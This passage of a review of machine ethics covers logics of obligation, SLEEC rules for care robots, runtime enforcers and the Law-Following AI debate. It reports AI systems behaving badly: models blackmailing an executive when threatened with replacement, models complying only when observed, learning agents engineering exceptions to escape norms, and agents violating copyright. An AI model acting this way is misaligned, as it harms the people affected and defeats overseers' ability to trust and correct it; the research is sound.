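In the last row, the robot withholds the record under the strict rule and shares it under the lenient one. A robot that represented only the request and the record could not tell any of these three patients apart.

Professional guidance gives patients' expectations a similar role. The General Optical Council's *Disclosing confidential information* says that British opticians should rely on implied consent only when patients would not be surprised to learn how their information is used, and should ask for explicit consent for uses that patients would not reasonably expect. The GMC, which regulates British doctors, also recognises both kinds of consent in *Disclosing patients' personal information*. According to Medical Protection's *New GMC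 Confidentiality guidance*, doctors should seek explicit consent where practicable if patients are likely to be surprised that their doctor can see information from other healthcare providers.

A patient may expect the robot to share her record even though she refused, because nobody listened the last time. The strict rule would permit sharing here, so the designer would need another norm that forbids sharing unless the robot can rule out a refusal. The robot can also be wrong about what she expects. As with the cyclist, it would then violate no norm that refers only to its own beliefs.

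In practice, the robot should ask her. But Engesser and Ciabattoni's problem covers a single choice with fixed beliefs, so it cannot represent how asking now would make it lawful to share the record in five minutes. The logic also has no operators for time, which the medication robot would need for deadlines and later records. Grossi et al. (2021) addressed part of this gap with an operator that describes how new information changes an agent's obligations.

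### Why the logic has no duty to know

Pacuit and colleagues contrast the case of the doctor and her neighbour with that of a hospital whose patient is having a heart attack. The hospital has a duty to be aware of its patients' condition at all times, so it cannot excuse itself by saying that nobody noticed.

Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic cannot express a duty to believe something. Beliefs can appear in the condition of a norm but not in what the norm requires, so the logic can express "if the car believes *p*, it must do *q*" but not "the car must believe *p*". This is a serious limit in law, where responsibility often depends on what a person ought to have known.

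Duties to know cause problems in other logics too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Epistemic Obligation (Åqvist 1967)* gives the example of Jones, who guards a bank during a robbery:

1. Jones ought to know that somebody is robbing the bank.
2. If Jones knows this, then somebody is robbing the bank.
3. In standard deontic logic, if one thing implies another and the first ought to be so, the second ought to be so as well.
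4. Therefore, somebody ought to be robbing the bank.

The paradox arises because nobody can know something false. A duty to believe would avoid it, because beliefs can be false, but a guard who believed every night that a robbery was happening would be of little use.

A designer could get around the limit by writing a duty to look. For example, the car could have a duty to check its right-hand camera whenever it has not ruled out a cyclist. This duty fits the logic because the car can decide to check a camera, and it would apply to some of the cars that the rewritten duty to make way does not cover. However, even a careless check would satisfy it.

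### Averages in place of worst cases

*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) proposes a deontic action model logic that does include actions that change what people know. It also derives obligations differently, from numerical scores the designer gives every possible outcome for desirability. An agent ought to take the action with the highest expected value. For now, the logic treats all the situations an agent considers possible as equally likely, so the expected value is a plain average.

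Cignarale applies it to a standard puzzle. Ten miners are together in shaft A or shaft B, but nobody knows which, and floodwater is rising. Blocking the shaft they are in saves all ten, and blocking the other kills all ten. If the rescuers block neither, one miner dies. Blocking either shaft saves (10 + 0) / 2 = 5 miners on average, and blocking neither saves nine. The rescuers ought to block neither, although they know another choice would save everyone. A worst-case rule gives the same answer, because blocking a shaft could save nobody, while blocking neither always saves nine.

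The two approaches disagree in Cignarale's other example, which closely resembles one from Pacuit and colleagues. Alice must choose between two drugs. Drug 1 almost always works, but it does nothing for patients with an allergy. Drug 2 works 40 per cent of the time for everyone. The patient has the allergy, but Alice doesn't know that. Her average for drug 1 is (100 + 0) / 2 = 50, compared with 40 for drug 2, so she ought to give drug 1. If she compared worst cases, drug 1 would score 0 and drug 2 would score 40, so she would give drug 2.

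Treating situations as equally likely also makes the result depend on how the designer lists them. Suppose the designer divides "allergic" into "mildly allergic" and "severely allergic", and drug 1 fails in both cases. Its average falls to (100 + 0 + 0) / 3 ≈ 33, and Alice now ought to give drug 2, although nobody has learned anything about the patient. Cignarale plans to add probabilities, which the logic from Ramírez Abarca and Broersen already includes. If Alice assigned the allergy a probability of 1 per cent, drug 1 would have an expected value of about 99 however the designer divided up the allergies.

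Alice's colleague Bethany knows about the allergy and knows that Alice does not. If Alice learned of it, she would have a duty to give drug 2. Cignarale uses this to derive Bethany's duty to tell her. The derivation requires reasoning about what Bethany knows about Alice's knowledge, and about how a message would change Alice's knowledge. Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic can represent what Bethany knows, but not the change a message would make.

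But telling Alice does not seem to raise the average. Bethany thinks Alice could give either drug 1 (worth 0) or drug 2 (worth 40). The average is 20 whether or not Bethany speaks, because the calculation doesn't predict which drug Alice would then choose. The formula for Bethany's duty requires her to tell Alice only because it also requires Alice to end up knowing about the allergy.

Another drawback for an agent bound by law is that this logic has no written norms. An action is obligatory because it leads to the best expected outcome, and the paper leaves prohibitions and permissions to future work. A designer could make unlawful outcomes less desirable, but an inspector would then find a low number for those outcomes rather than a rule like those in Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic.

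### An agent that adjusts its own obligations

Written norms have even less authority in NAEL (Non-Anthropocentric Ethical Logic). In *NAEL*, Lerma and Peñaloza (2025) argue that machine ethics relies too heavily on human moral rules, and that an artificial agent should develop ethical behaviour by interacting with its surroundings.

They build on active inference, a theory in which an agent keeps predicting what it will observe and acts to reduce the gap between its predictions and its observations. A quantity called free energy measures the gap. A NAEL agent tries to minimise the expected free energy of everyone affected, not only its own:

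G = expected free energy of agent 1 + … + expected free energy of agent *N* + a term for the environment

Neural networks make the predictions, and three logics help to assess the possible actions. Deontic logic covers obligations, standpoint logic covers other agents' points of view, and subjective logic covers uncertain beliefs. In subjective logic, a belief consists of three numbers that measure belief, disbelief and uncertainty and add up to 1. If half the evidence suggests that the patient took her tablet and half suggests that she didn't, the robot's belief might be (0.5, 0.5, 0). With no evidence, it would be (0, 0, 1). A single probability of 0.5 could describe either case, and so could the statement that the robot "considers it possible" that she took the tablet.

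Lerma and Peñaloza illustrate NAEL with an agent that divides water among two communities and a wildlife sanctuary during a drought. One plan gives 70 per cent to the first community, 30 per cent to the second and nothing to the sanctuary. The other gives each community 40 per cent and the sanctuary 20 per cent. The first plan may fulfil more of the agent's immediate obligations, but the agent chooses the second if that plan has lower total free energy. This rule is hard to reconcile with their description of the architecture, in which the logics exclude actions that violate ethical principles before the agent compares the rest. They give no free-energy figures for the plans, so the example does not show which the agent would choose.

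Two other features would worry a lawyer. The agent may give a community less priority when data about it is very uncertain, so a village with a broken water gauge could receive less water. In Engesser and Ciabattoni's car example, by contrast, uncertainty about the cyclist led to more protection for the cyclist. NAEL agents also adjust the weights of their obligations as they learn. This may suit an agent learning local customs, but a water company's legal duty to supply a village does not weaken because the company's software has learned to predict the village's demand for water.

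The open problems Lerma and Peñaloza list include formal guarantees of safety, the amount of computation needed to calculate free energy for many agents, and the difficulty of explaining some decisions. They recommend NAEL for settings full of uncertainty and ethical ambiguity, where systems that follow rigid rules would fail.

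## Turning regulations into rules a robot can run

Engesser and Ciabattoni's logic starts from norms already written down. Researchers at York, Toronto and elsewhere have worked on the earlier step, in which lawyers, ethicists, engineers and users turn general principles into rules for a particular machine. The researchers call these SLEEC rules, short for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. A rule can have several of these sources, as when a rule about closing the curtains comes from both privacy law and good manners.

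### From respect for autonomy to a rule about falls

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, illustrate the process with ALMI, a home robot for a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments. It helps to cook pasta and calls for help after a fall. The team chose these tasks with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. One of ALMI's rules came about like this:

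1. **Capabilities.** Engineers list what the robot can perceive and do. ALMI can detect a person on the floor and call emergency support.
2. **Principles.** Lawyers, ethicists, users and others identify the principles that these capabilities affect. Calling for help that somebody doesn't want affects their autonomy.
3. **Proxies.** "Autonomy" is too abstract for a robot to check, so the group picks something concrete to stand in for it. Here the proxy is assent, which the robot can obtain by asking and listening.
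4. **Rule.** The group writes the rule in a small formal language built from words such as "when", "then", "within" and "unless".

The finished rule has five parts:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The robot detects a person on the floor |
| Response | Call emergency support |
| Deadline | Within 4 minutes |
| Exception | The person does not assent |
| Response under the exception | Do not call emergency support for 4 minutes |

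A rule can have several exceptions, as well as an "otherwise" clause that says what to do if the robot misses the deadline. *Specification, Validation and Verification of Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Requirements* (Yaman, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2023) includes such a clause in a rule for a firefighting drone. If the drone starts filming near a person, it must sound an alarm within two seconds, and otherwise fly home.

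### A fall, a refusal and a smoke alarm

Yaman and colleagues' tool translates each rule into a process, a mathematical description of which events may happen and in what order. An event called "tock" marks each unit of time. To compare two rules, a model checker runs their processes side by side and looks for a point where one rule requires an event that the other forbids.

Another ALMI rule requires a call to emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Suppose the user falls at noon and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds at 12.01. The checker finds a conflict, because the smoke rule requires a call by 12.03 but the fall rule forbids one until 12.04.

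The same tool finds redundant rules. If one rule requires the drone to sound its alarm when it films near a person, and another requires it to do so within two seconds, the first is unnecessary.

Some faults appear only when a tool checks the whole set of rules against the robot's purpose. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, translate all the rules into logic, along with behaviour that the designers want or fear. In one of their examples, a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. It can therefore stay for at most 25 minutes after the fall, but the designers wanted it to be able to stay for 30. The tool flags such rules as over-restrictive. It flags a set of rules as insufficient if the robot could obey all of them and still do something the designers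 had listed as harmful. As with Dennis and Fisher's scenario tests, the tool can check only for behaviour that somebody has already thought of.

A check of this kind found a worse problem in ALMI's fall rule, which forbade the robot to call for help when the person was unconscious and so could not assent. Calinescu and colleagues revised the rule so that a lack of assent blocks a call only if the person is responsive. ALMI would need a new capability to detect responsiveness. To resolve the conflict with the smoke alarm, they also shortened the ban on calling from four minutes to one.

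The shorter ban doesn't fully remove the conflict. If the alarm sounds at noon and the user falls 90 seconds later and refuses help, the smoke rule requires a call by 12.02, but the fall rule forbids one until 30 seconds after that deadline. A robot that called as soon as the alarm sounded would avoid the problem, but the rules allow it to wait. The paper describes the running robot as giving the smoke alarm priority, but the written rules don't include that priority.

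The change also weakens every refusal, even when there is no fire. If a user clearly says no to a call, the rule now lets the robot call anyway after one minute. It is hard to imagine a law that lets an adult's refusal of help expire after a minute. An exception for fires would have resolved the conflict without shortening the ban in all other cases.

### Sixty-two faults in 233 rules

Feng and colleagues applied their tool to nine systems, at stages from early design to deployment:

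| System | Rules |
|---|---|
| ALMI home robot | 39 |
| Robot that helps people dress | 31 |
| Patient health monitor | 29 |
| Monitor of drivers' attention | 28 |
| Triage in hospital emergency departments | 26 |
| Checker of data-processing agreements against EU data-protection law | 26 |
| Factory robot arms | 20 |
| Self-driving car that responds to emergency vehicles | 19 |
| Drone that detects tree diseases | 15 |

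The teams had reviewed and agreed the rules by hand, but the analysis still reported 62 faults, about one for every four rules. This is good evidence that careful reading is not enough. The eight people who wrote the rules included one lawyer, an ethicist, a philosopher and a psychologist. All eight also co-wrote the paper, though none of them built the tool, so the study is weaker evidence of how lawyers new to the project would cope.

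*LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes the tool as an editor that highlights the clauses responsible for a fault, and reports a preliminary study with eight stakeholders. Feng and colleagues exclude one class of conflict from its checks, in which the rules eventually become impossible to obey even though none of them directly blocks another's response.

### Checking the robot's design

Besides checking that the rules are consistent, the York tools check whether a model of the robot's software obeys them. Calinescu and colleagues give an example in which engineers let ALMI finish its current task before responding to an emergency. The checker produces a run in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and the robot takes five minutes to call for help, exceeding the four-minute limit.

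Yaman and colleagues checked a dressing robot's design against four rules, and it satisfied three. Under the fourth, if the robot abandons dressing, it should get the user's agreement to try again within two minutes. If it doesn't get that agreement, it should call support, provided the user consents. An engineer had separately required the robot to call support within one minute of a fall. The checker found a run in which the user falls, the robot abandons dressing, and the fourth rule delays the call.

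The translation of the fourth rule adds a ban on early calls that is not in the rule's wording. It allows only the response currently due and blocks the other responses that the rule mentions. Under the definitions that Feng and colleagues use, an early call would not break the rule. The same sentence therefore means different things in the two tools, and a lawyer who approved it would have no reason to suspect that in one of them it delays help for somebody lying on the floor.

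### What remains unsolved

Calinescu and colleagues want a project to stop if any stage fails, for example because the stakeholders cannot agree or because the robot would need a capability that nobody can build. They count such a cancellation as a good outcome. They also list five groups of unsolved problems:

- **Abstract principles.** International guidelines name values such as human dignity, but turning them into rules for a dressing robot takes a lot of work, and few fields have guidance of their own.
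- **Ambiguity and conflict.** People interpret values differently, and there is no formal test of when a set of rules and exceptions is sufficient.
- **Engineering.** Designers must trace each abstract rule to low-level actions, and reading people's intentions takes a lot of computing power. Time is a further difficulty, since consent may need renewing after days or weeks while a robot makes decisions in fractions of a second.
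- **Change after deployment.** A robot may have to adapt to a new user's customs without losing the guarantees it had at the start.
- **Training.** Lawyers sometimes ask for rules that are technically impossible, and engineers overlook the subtleties of the rules they get.

### An enforcer that can interrupt the robot

For a robot to follow SLEEC rules, some program must apply them while it runs. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) gave the rules a precise logical form that ordinary solvers can process. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, built on this to make an enforcer, a separate program that runs alongside the robot's own software. Their example is a humanoid robot in a rehabilitation centre that guides patients with diabetes through exercises and meals. The enforcer works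 in a loop:

1. It reads the robot's sensors and converts the readings into conditions such as "the room is too warm".
2. It evaluates all the rules and works out which obligations are now due.
3. It translates those obligations into tasks and sends them to the robot's planner.
4. The planner carries them out in place of whatever it had planned.

The enforcer can therefore add an action, such as alerting a nurse, or replace one, such as by suspending an exercise session. It handles a ban as an obligation too. If a visitor without permission asks for medical data, the robot must withhold the data and explain why. Unlike Arkin's governor, which examined each proposed attack, the enforcer does not examine each action the robot proposes. If no rule's conditions hold, it treats the robot's behavior as acceptable, so an action that nobody wrote a rule about goes ahead.

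The enforcer also depends on the robot obeying it. De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot ignores an obligation, or if the rules are incomplete, the system can end up in an unacceptable state it cannot recover from. But an administrator can load new rules while the robot is running, and the enforcer keeps a log that people can inspect.

De Sanctis and colleagues tested nine rules in 750 cases with randomly chosen conditions, and the enforcer produced the expected obligation every time. The robot received its obligation an average of 76.1 milliseconds after conditions changed, and 104 milliseconds at most. Evaluating the rules took under 2 milliseconds of that, and message passing and other processing took the rest. In a further 5,500 tests on artificial sets of up to 1,200 clauses, evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. Realistic sets are much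 smaller, so delay is unlikely to be an obstacle for a care robot.

These tests simulated the robot's perception, so they included no sensor errors. The team also demonstrated one rule on a real humanoid robot, but that prototype did not yet implement time limits.

The expected answers came from the same interpretation of the rules that the enforcer uses, so the tests could not show whether that interpretation was sensible. The mealtime rule suggests that it sometimes isn't. If a patient is not ready to eat, the robot reminds her. The rule then lists three exceptions:

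- If she is asleep, the robot wakes her gently, and alerts a nurse if this takes more than five minutes.
- If she is in the dreaming stage of sleep, it lets her sleep and informs a nurse.
- If she is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), it alerts a nurse.

The enforcer applies an exception only if all the earlier ones hold too. A patient who is awake and at risk of hypoglycaemia therefore gets a reminder to eat, and this rule doesn't alert a nurse. In the York language, the last exception that holds takes priority whether or not the earlier ones hold, so the robot would alert a nurse. It can also be unclear whether an exception in a statute qualifies the main rule or only the exception before it, and a programmer should not have to guess which.

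### A learning agent with advisers

Both the York tools and the enforcer work only if people can write the rules and their exceptions by hand. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) designed a pipeline for agents that learn by trial and error. It is called π-NoCCHIO because a group of programmed advisers serves as the learning agent's conscience, as the cricket did for Pinocchio.

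Each adviser represents a stakeholder. In an earlier architecture that the thesis builds on, the stakeholders included the user, the manufacturer and law enforcement. The advisers argue about whether a norm applies in the current situation. For example, one might argue that a taxi must not speed, another that the passenger is having a heart attack, and a third that the road is icy, which would restore the speed limit. A symbolic program works out which arguments hold up against the others, and the agent learns from these verdicts as well as from its ordinary rewards.

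One way to combine the two is a lexicographic rule. Like Ethan's ranking, it puts expected violations first and uses the reward only to break ties. Learned estimates are rarely exactly equal, so a strict version would almost never use the reward. This is presumably why Alcaraz also tested a variant called δ-lexicographic selection.

Writing out every exception to a norm is laborious, so another part of the pipeline extracts the advisers' arguments from examples of their decisions. But if the examples showed officials routinely tolerating small breaches, the program might learn an exception that the law doesn't contain.

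Alcaraz evaluated each part of the pipeline separately, measuring the learning agent's rewards and violations in simulated taxi worlds and comparing the extraction method's accuracy with that of a standard classifier on several datasets. These tests are still far from the conditions a robot would face in somebody's home, and Alcaraz leaves formal guarantees and more complex settings to future work.

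The thesis also describes a legally important problem that Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. A learning agent may learn to escape a norm by bringing about the exception. Suppose the medication robot must get the patient's consent except in an emergency, and it earns a reward for every dose taken. It might learn to wait until she is ill enough for the exception to apply. It would then break no rule as written, although most courts would disapprove of the robot letting the emergency develop.

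Detecting this is difficult because an agent may have a good reason to enter a situation where a norm no longer applies. Alcaraz's tests varied whether the agent or something else had removed the norm, whether the agent could have reached its goal while fully complying, and whether a second goal required it to enter the exception anyway. Lawyers would ask similar questions to find out whether a person had deliberately created an excuse.

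### A missing record and an unprompted tablet

SLEEC rules suit regulated actions better than any of the earlier systems. One line can state the medication robot's duty to keep records: when it hands over a dose, it stores a record within five minutes, and otherwise alerts the nurse. A tool can check both the deadline and the fallback against the robot's design. Ethan and the Bristol robots had no way to express such a duty.

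Conditions that must hold before an action are harder to express, because every rule starts with an event and governs only what happens after it. A designer could write that when the patient asks for her tablet, the robot hands it over unless the prescription is invalid, in which case it refuses. But the rule would not apply if the robot offered her a tablet without being asked. The York language allows a rule's responses before its trigger occurs, and it requires every ban to have a time limit. The designer could add an event for "about to hand over a tablet", but would then have to prove that every handover starts with that event.

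### A pile of laundry on the floor

The rules handle uncertainty poorly. A trigger either occurs or does not, and a typical condition is either true or false. Yaman and colleagues note that a robot may infer some measures, such as a user's distress, from heart rate, facial expression and tone of voice. The rule receives a level of distress with no indication of how reliable it is. Yaman and colleagues planned to add probabilities to the language.

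If ALMI checked for a fall once a minute and wrongly reported one in 1 of every 1,000 checks, it would report about 1.4 false falls a day. Under the original rule, if the robot mistook a pile of laundry for a person and asked whether it needed help, the silence counted as a lack of assent and the robot made no call. Under the revised rule, the robot treats silence as a sign that the person is unresponsive, so it must call emergency support. The revision could save an unconscious user's life, but it also turns false alarms like this one into needless emergency calls. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common real falls are and how serious a needless call is, and the rule includes neither.

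A designer could use one event for a possible fall, after which the robot asks "Are you okay?", and another for a confirmed fall, after which it calls for help. But the conflict checker would still have no information about how likely any of the conflicts it finds were.

The rules also handle states of mind poorly. "The user assents" is a single yes-or-no measure, so it is true whether she understands the question or says yes because she thinks the robot will tell her daughter if she refuses. A designer could add a measure for "she believes that refusing will get her into trouble", and a rule that makes the robot reassure her and ask again. But the language can only read the measure's value, so something else, perhaps a reasoner like Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's, would have to work out what she believes.

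### Who decides that 26 degrees is too warm

Under its rules, the rehabilitation robot closes the door before a training session to protect the patient's privacy, unless the room is too warm. The program defines "too warm" as 26 degrees Celsius or above. That number seems reasonable, but somebody had to choose it, because neither the rule nor the principles behind it specify one. Somebody also has to define "particularly distressed", the condition that allows a patient a different meal, and would have to do the same for the vague words in a statute.

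De Sanctis and colleagues asked four academics in computer science and related areas to review their rules. The reviewers disagreed about the reason for the rule that withholds medical data when the patient hasn't consented. One considered it a legal requirement, while two others thought it protected the patient's autonomy. The team sided with the first. This choice changed only the documentation, but the reason for a consent rule can affect how to interpret it. If the rule protects her autonomy, a hurried "yes" from a patient who feels pressured may not be enough.

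That was also the only one of the nine rules the team labelled "legal". The rule that the enforcer runs contains only conditions and obligations, not the label, so the enforcer treats the legal rule on medical data the same way as the rule about encouraging a tired patient. Arkin's governor at least recorded where each constraint came from.

Stakeholders can agree on a working definition, and the SLEEC process makes it more likely that a lawyer will see it before the robot goes into use. But their agreement does not bind a regulator or a court. If a court later ruled that a nod was not valid consent, every check of the old rules would still pass. Somebody would have to notice the ruling, find the code that sets "the user assents" to true, and change it.

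## Language-model agents and the duty to obey the law

An agent built on a language model could look up and read a court's ruling on nods. A language model is a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to continue a passage. Developers train it further to follow instructions, and they turn it into an agent by connecting it to software tools. The model writes a request, such as "open the patient's prescription". Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result as text, and the model continues from there until it finishes the task.

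Nobody has to translate a statute into triggers and deadlines for a language-model agent. According to O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) in *Law-Following AI*, legal scholars used to picture law-abiding machines as programs with a few hard-coded rules because they assumed computers could not cope with the open wording of real laws. O'Keefe and colleagues think that current models can already reason about statutes "with some reliability", and that future agents will be able to find the applicable law, track changes to it and consult a lawyer in hard cases.

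A designer who uses a language model gives up the explicit decision procedure that a model checker needs. Anybody could read the ranking behind Ethan's choices, but a language model's choices come from billions of learned numbers, none of which stands for "record every dose". The same request can also produce different answers on different runs. A designer can still put an explicit rule program between the model and its tools and prove properties of that program, but the evidence about the model itself comes mostly from testing and observing it.

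### Loyal only within the law

O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to work loyally for their principal, the person or organisation whose instructions they follow, but to refuse illegal acts even when these would benefit the principal. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would probably do the principal more harm than good. A henchman handling a landlord's paperwork might forge a signature that nobody would check, but not one that a court was likely to examine.

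Their main argument comes from the law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others. An employee must follow lawful instructions but has no duty to follow unlawful ones. Courts will not enforce a promise to do something illegal, and an employee who breaks the law on orders is personally liable. These rules assume that whoever does the work has legal duties. If an employer replaces the employee with software that has none, the software has no legal reason to refuse unlawful instructions.

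O'Keefe and colleagues add that the law already builds obedience into other artificial actors. States grant company charters only for lawful purposes and can dissolve companies that keep breaking the law. Directors who deliberately make a company break the law breach their own duties, and soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders. Punishment after the event works especially badly in government, where immunities often protect officials and the state. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) therefore call it essential to verify that an agent will obey the law, even when told not to, before giving it government power.

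The analogy with employees is incomplete, because liability deters an employee by threatening her savings or her freedom, and software has neither. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore add a second duty, which requires the people who develop or use agents to make sure that the agents follow the law. The agent's own duty still matters, partly because an employer is liable for an employee's wrong only if the employee has committed one. To apply that rule to software, a court must first be able to say that the software's own conduct was wrongful.

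### Duties without rights

An AI agent does not have to be a legal person to have legal duties. O'Keefe and colleagues define a "legal actor" as an entity to which the law attributes actions and on which it imposes duties. A legal person also has rights. Conversely, the law already protects young children, corpses and some rivers while imposing few or no duties on them. To the objection that an AI agent is only a tool, O'Keefe and colleagues reply that nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could sense that it was about to be used for murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

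They acknowledge that the clearest historical case of beings with duties and no rights is slavery, an ugly precedent that they reject as a model. They also concede that people may come under pressure to grant rights to agents that play a large part in economic life.

Many legal duties also depend on a state of mind. Fraud, for example, usually requires that the speaker knew a statement was false or was reckless about it. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu's calculus had operators for knowledge and intention, but a language model has no such entries to inspect. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that courts could infer these states from outside evidence, as they do with people:

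- A rule could treat an agent as knowing whatever somebody had put into its input.
- Its instructions could count as evidence of what it intended.
- So could the reasoning that many models write out before they act, though this text does not always reflect how the model reached its decision, so the absence of guilty "thoughts" proves little.
- Lawmakers could drop the mental element for machines. An agent that never makes a false statement to obtain somebody's property complies with the law on fraud, whatever it intended.

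The last option appeals to designers because it is the easiest to test. But it would forbid honest mistakes, so an agent that passed on a wrong price in good faith would break the rule.

### Which laws, and how much risk

O'Keefe and colleagues give priority to central parts of constitutional and criminal law and to basic tort law, the law on compensating people for harm, and do not insist that agents obey every law. They write that it matters more for an agent to refrain from murder than from jaywalking. This is sensible for a first policy, but most regulated actions fall outside these core laws. A medication robot that obeyed only the core laws would refuse to poison a patient but might hand over a tablet without recording it.

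The article treats uncertainty about what the law means as an open problem. An agent that relied on its own reading might act on eccentric conclusions. It could instead predict how a court would rule, but many rules that bind governments never come before a court. The agent would also have to ignore some correct predictions, such as that the evidence will disappear or that the president will issue a pardon. And if every agent follows the courts, a single judge could quickly change the behaviour of all of them. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country.

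They are also open to letting an agent run some legal risk, which seems unavoidable when the law is unclear. The agent then needs calibrated estimates, meaning that about 95 per cent of the acts it rates as 95 per cent likely to be lawful are lawful. If it may act whenever its estimate is at least 95 per cent, but only 80 per cent of the acts it rates at 95 per cent are lawful, then among those acts it breaks the law four times as often as its estimate implies.

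### Investment funds and faked obedience

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, accepts the legal half of the proposal but doubts the technical half. As existing examples of legal actors that are not legal persons, she cites Spain's *entidades sin personalidad jurídica*, which include investment funds and communities of flat owners, and Britain's authorised unit trusts, a type of investment fund. These have their own tax identity and separate assets. Claimants can sue them without making every member liable, and the funds need a regulator's approval before they start. An AI agent set up this way might have money set aside to pay fines, and a regulator could withdraw its permission to run.

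These examples show that the law can fine a fund. They are weaker evidence that it can usefully give orders to a machine, because a fund's decisions are made by human managers, who can understand what a regulator requires and worry about their careers.

Hernandez Delgado's technical objection starts with the difference between the letter and the spirit of a law. An agent trained on the letter may look for the easiest way to satisfy the words. Told to give a tablet "with food", the medication robot could put a biscuit on the tray and count the condition as met. To follow the spirit, it must work out the rule's purpose, which she argues brings back the disputes about values that the proposal was supposed to avoid. She is right that the words alone don't settle a law's purpose, but finding that purpose is not quite the same problem as settling disputes about values. Judges who look for a statute's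 purpose work from its text, its history and earlier cases, which leave less room for their own morality than they would have without those sources.

Hernandez Delgado's stronger objection is that nobody knows how to make an agent reliably obey any constraint, legal or otherwise. She cites experiments in which the AI company Anthropic placed 16 leading models in simulated companies and gave them harmless goals, then either threatened to replace them or set their goals against the company's. Every major model did something harmful in some runs, such as blackmailing an executive, and explicit instructions against such behaviour reduced it but did not eliminate it. In another study, five of 25 models produced harmful output more readily when the scenario implied real use than when it implied a test. Hernandez Delgado fears "performative compliance", in which an agent behaves lawfully only while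 it appears to be observed.

The scenarios were artificial, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. She also reports more encouraging results from Mavi, Găitan and Coronado, who gave eight models 322 requests that would violate the laws of war. Most of the models refused over 90 per cent of the requests, and the best refused over 98 per cent, which still leaves up to six that it did not refuse. But these requests were openly illegal, whereas a working agent more often gets a lawful task that it could complete by unlawful means.

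O'Keefe and colleagues do not seem to have published a direct answer to the critique. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarises discussions among more than forty scholars in August 2025, the month before the critique appeared, and records no consensus. The original article already conceded that agents will not follow the law by default. O'Keefe and colleagues could reply that they put the burden of proof on whoever wants to deploy an agent in a sensitive post. If nobody can show that an agent obeys the law, it should not be deployed there, so the technical difficulty is a reason for the rule. This reply is weaker if agents can fake obedience, because a deceptive agent would pass the test. Hernandez Delgado therefore proposes repeated legal benchmarks in varied settings, training texts that portray AI systems as law-abiding, and monitoring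 after deployment. O'Keefe and colleagues could accept all of these without giving up their main claim.

### Two hundred photographs

*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tests what agents do when a lawful option is always available. The researchers gave agents 200 photographs, half of them public-domain images from the US National Park Service and half copyrighted images from a commercial stock library. They paired photographs of similar subject and quality, with no visible watermarks, so an agent could reliably tell them apart only by opening a small file that held the copyright notice.

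The agents had to choose a picture for a web page, for T-shirts and caps, or for a pitch to investors. Hui and colleagues worded each task in four ways: a plain request, a request with a reminder to respect copyright, a hurried request, and a hurried request that told the agent not to worry about licences. They ran each combination 240 times on 11 models, and 176 people without legal training did equivalent tasks. A violation meant choosing at least one copyrighted photograph. These are the violation rates for the human participants and five of the models, averaged over the three tasks:

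| | Plain | Reminder | Hurried | "Don't worry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human participants | 36% | 2% | 36% | 48% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 38% | 11% | 40% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 10% | 42% | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 13% | 43% | 26% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 45% | 19% | 48% | 52% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 50% | 25% | 54% | 66% |

Half of the photographs were under copyright, so an agent that picked one at random would commit a violation half of the time. Llama-4-Scout did no better than that on the plain request. Claude 4.5 Opus's violation rate of 38 per cent is what an agent would get if it acted on the copyright notice in about a quarter of the runs and picked at random in the rest. The agents completed more than 98 per cent of the tasks, so a developer who measured only task completion would not have noticed the violations.

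The reminder cut the violation rate by at least half for every model, which shows that the models were able to comply. But one violation in ten is still a lot for an agent that has just been explicitly told to obey the law. People did better, but the human sample was small. If each participant did one task, there were about 15 people in each cell, and the 2 per cent rate comes from one person among roughly 44. A group of that size with a true rate of 10 per cent would produce at most one violation about 6 per cent of the time.

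The last column comes closest to what O'Keefe and colleagues had in mind, since the principal disregards the law. Every closed commercial model violated copyright less often than on the plain request, perhaps because any mention of licences works as a reminder. All four open-weight models violated it more often. Hui and colleagues suggest that these models prioritised the user's wish to ignore licences. That would explain a violation rate near 50 per cent, but Llama-4-Scout's rate was 66 per cent, and it is unclear why it favoured the copyrighted pictures.

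Hui and colleagues examined records of 100 violations. In about 45, the agent never opened the copyright notice. In about 25, it opened the notice but used the picture anyway. Some of these agents reasoned that a picture in the project folder must already have a licence, while others lost track of which pictures were restricted after looking at many more. Under a rule that an agent knows whatever is in its input, the agent would have known about the restriction in all of these roughly 25 cases. In about 10 others, the agent acknowledged the risk but put the user's wishes first. The rest had various causes, including agents referring to files that did not exist.

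For an agent bound by law, the first group is the most worrying and probably the easiest to fix. A program outside the model could refuse to accept any picture until the agent had opened its notice. Copyright-Bench covers only the simplest kind of regulated action, with one condition the agent can check in a single step. It has no deadlines, later records or permissions that someone might withdraw midway. The newest of the 11 models dates from December 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

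### Fifteen texts and thirteen laws

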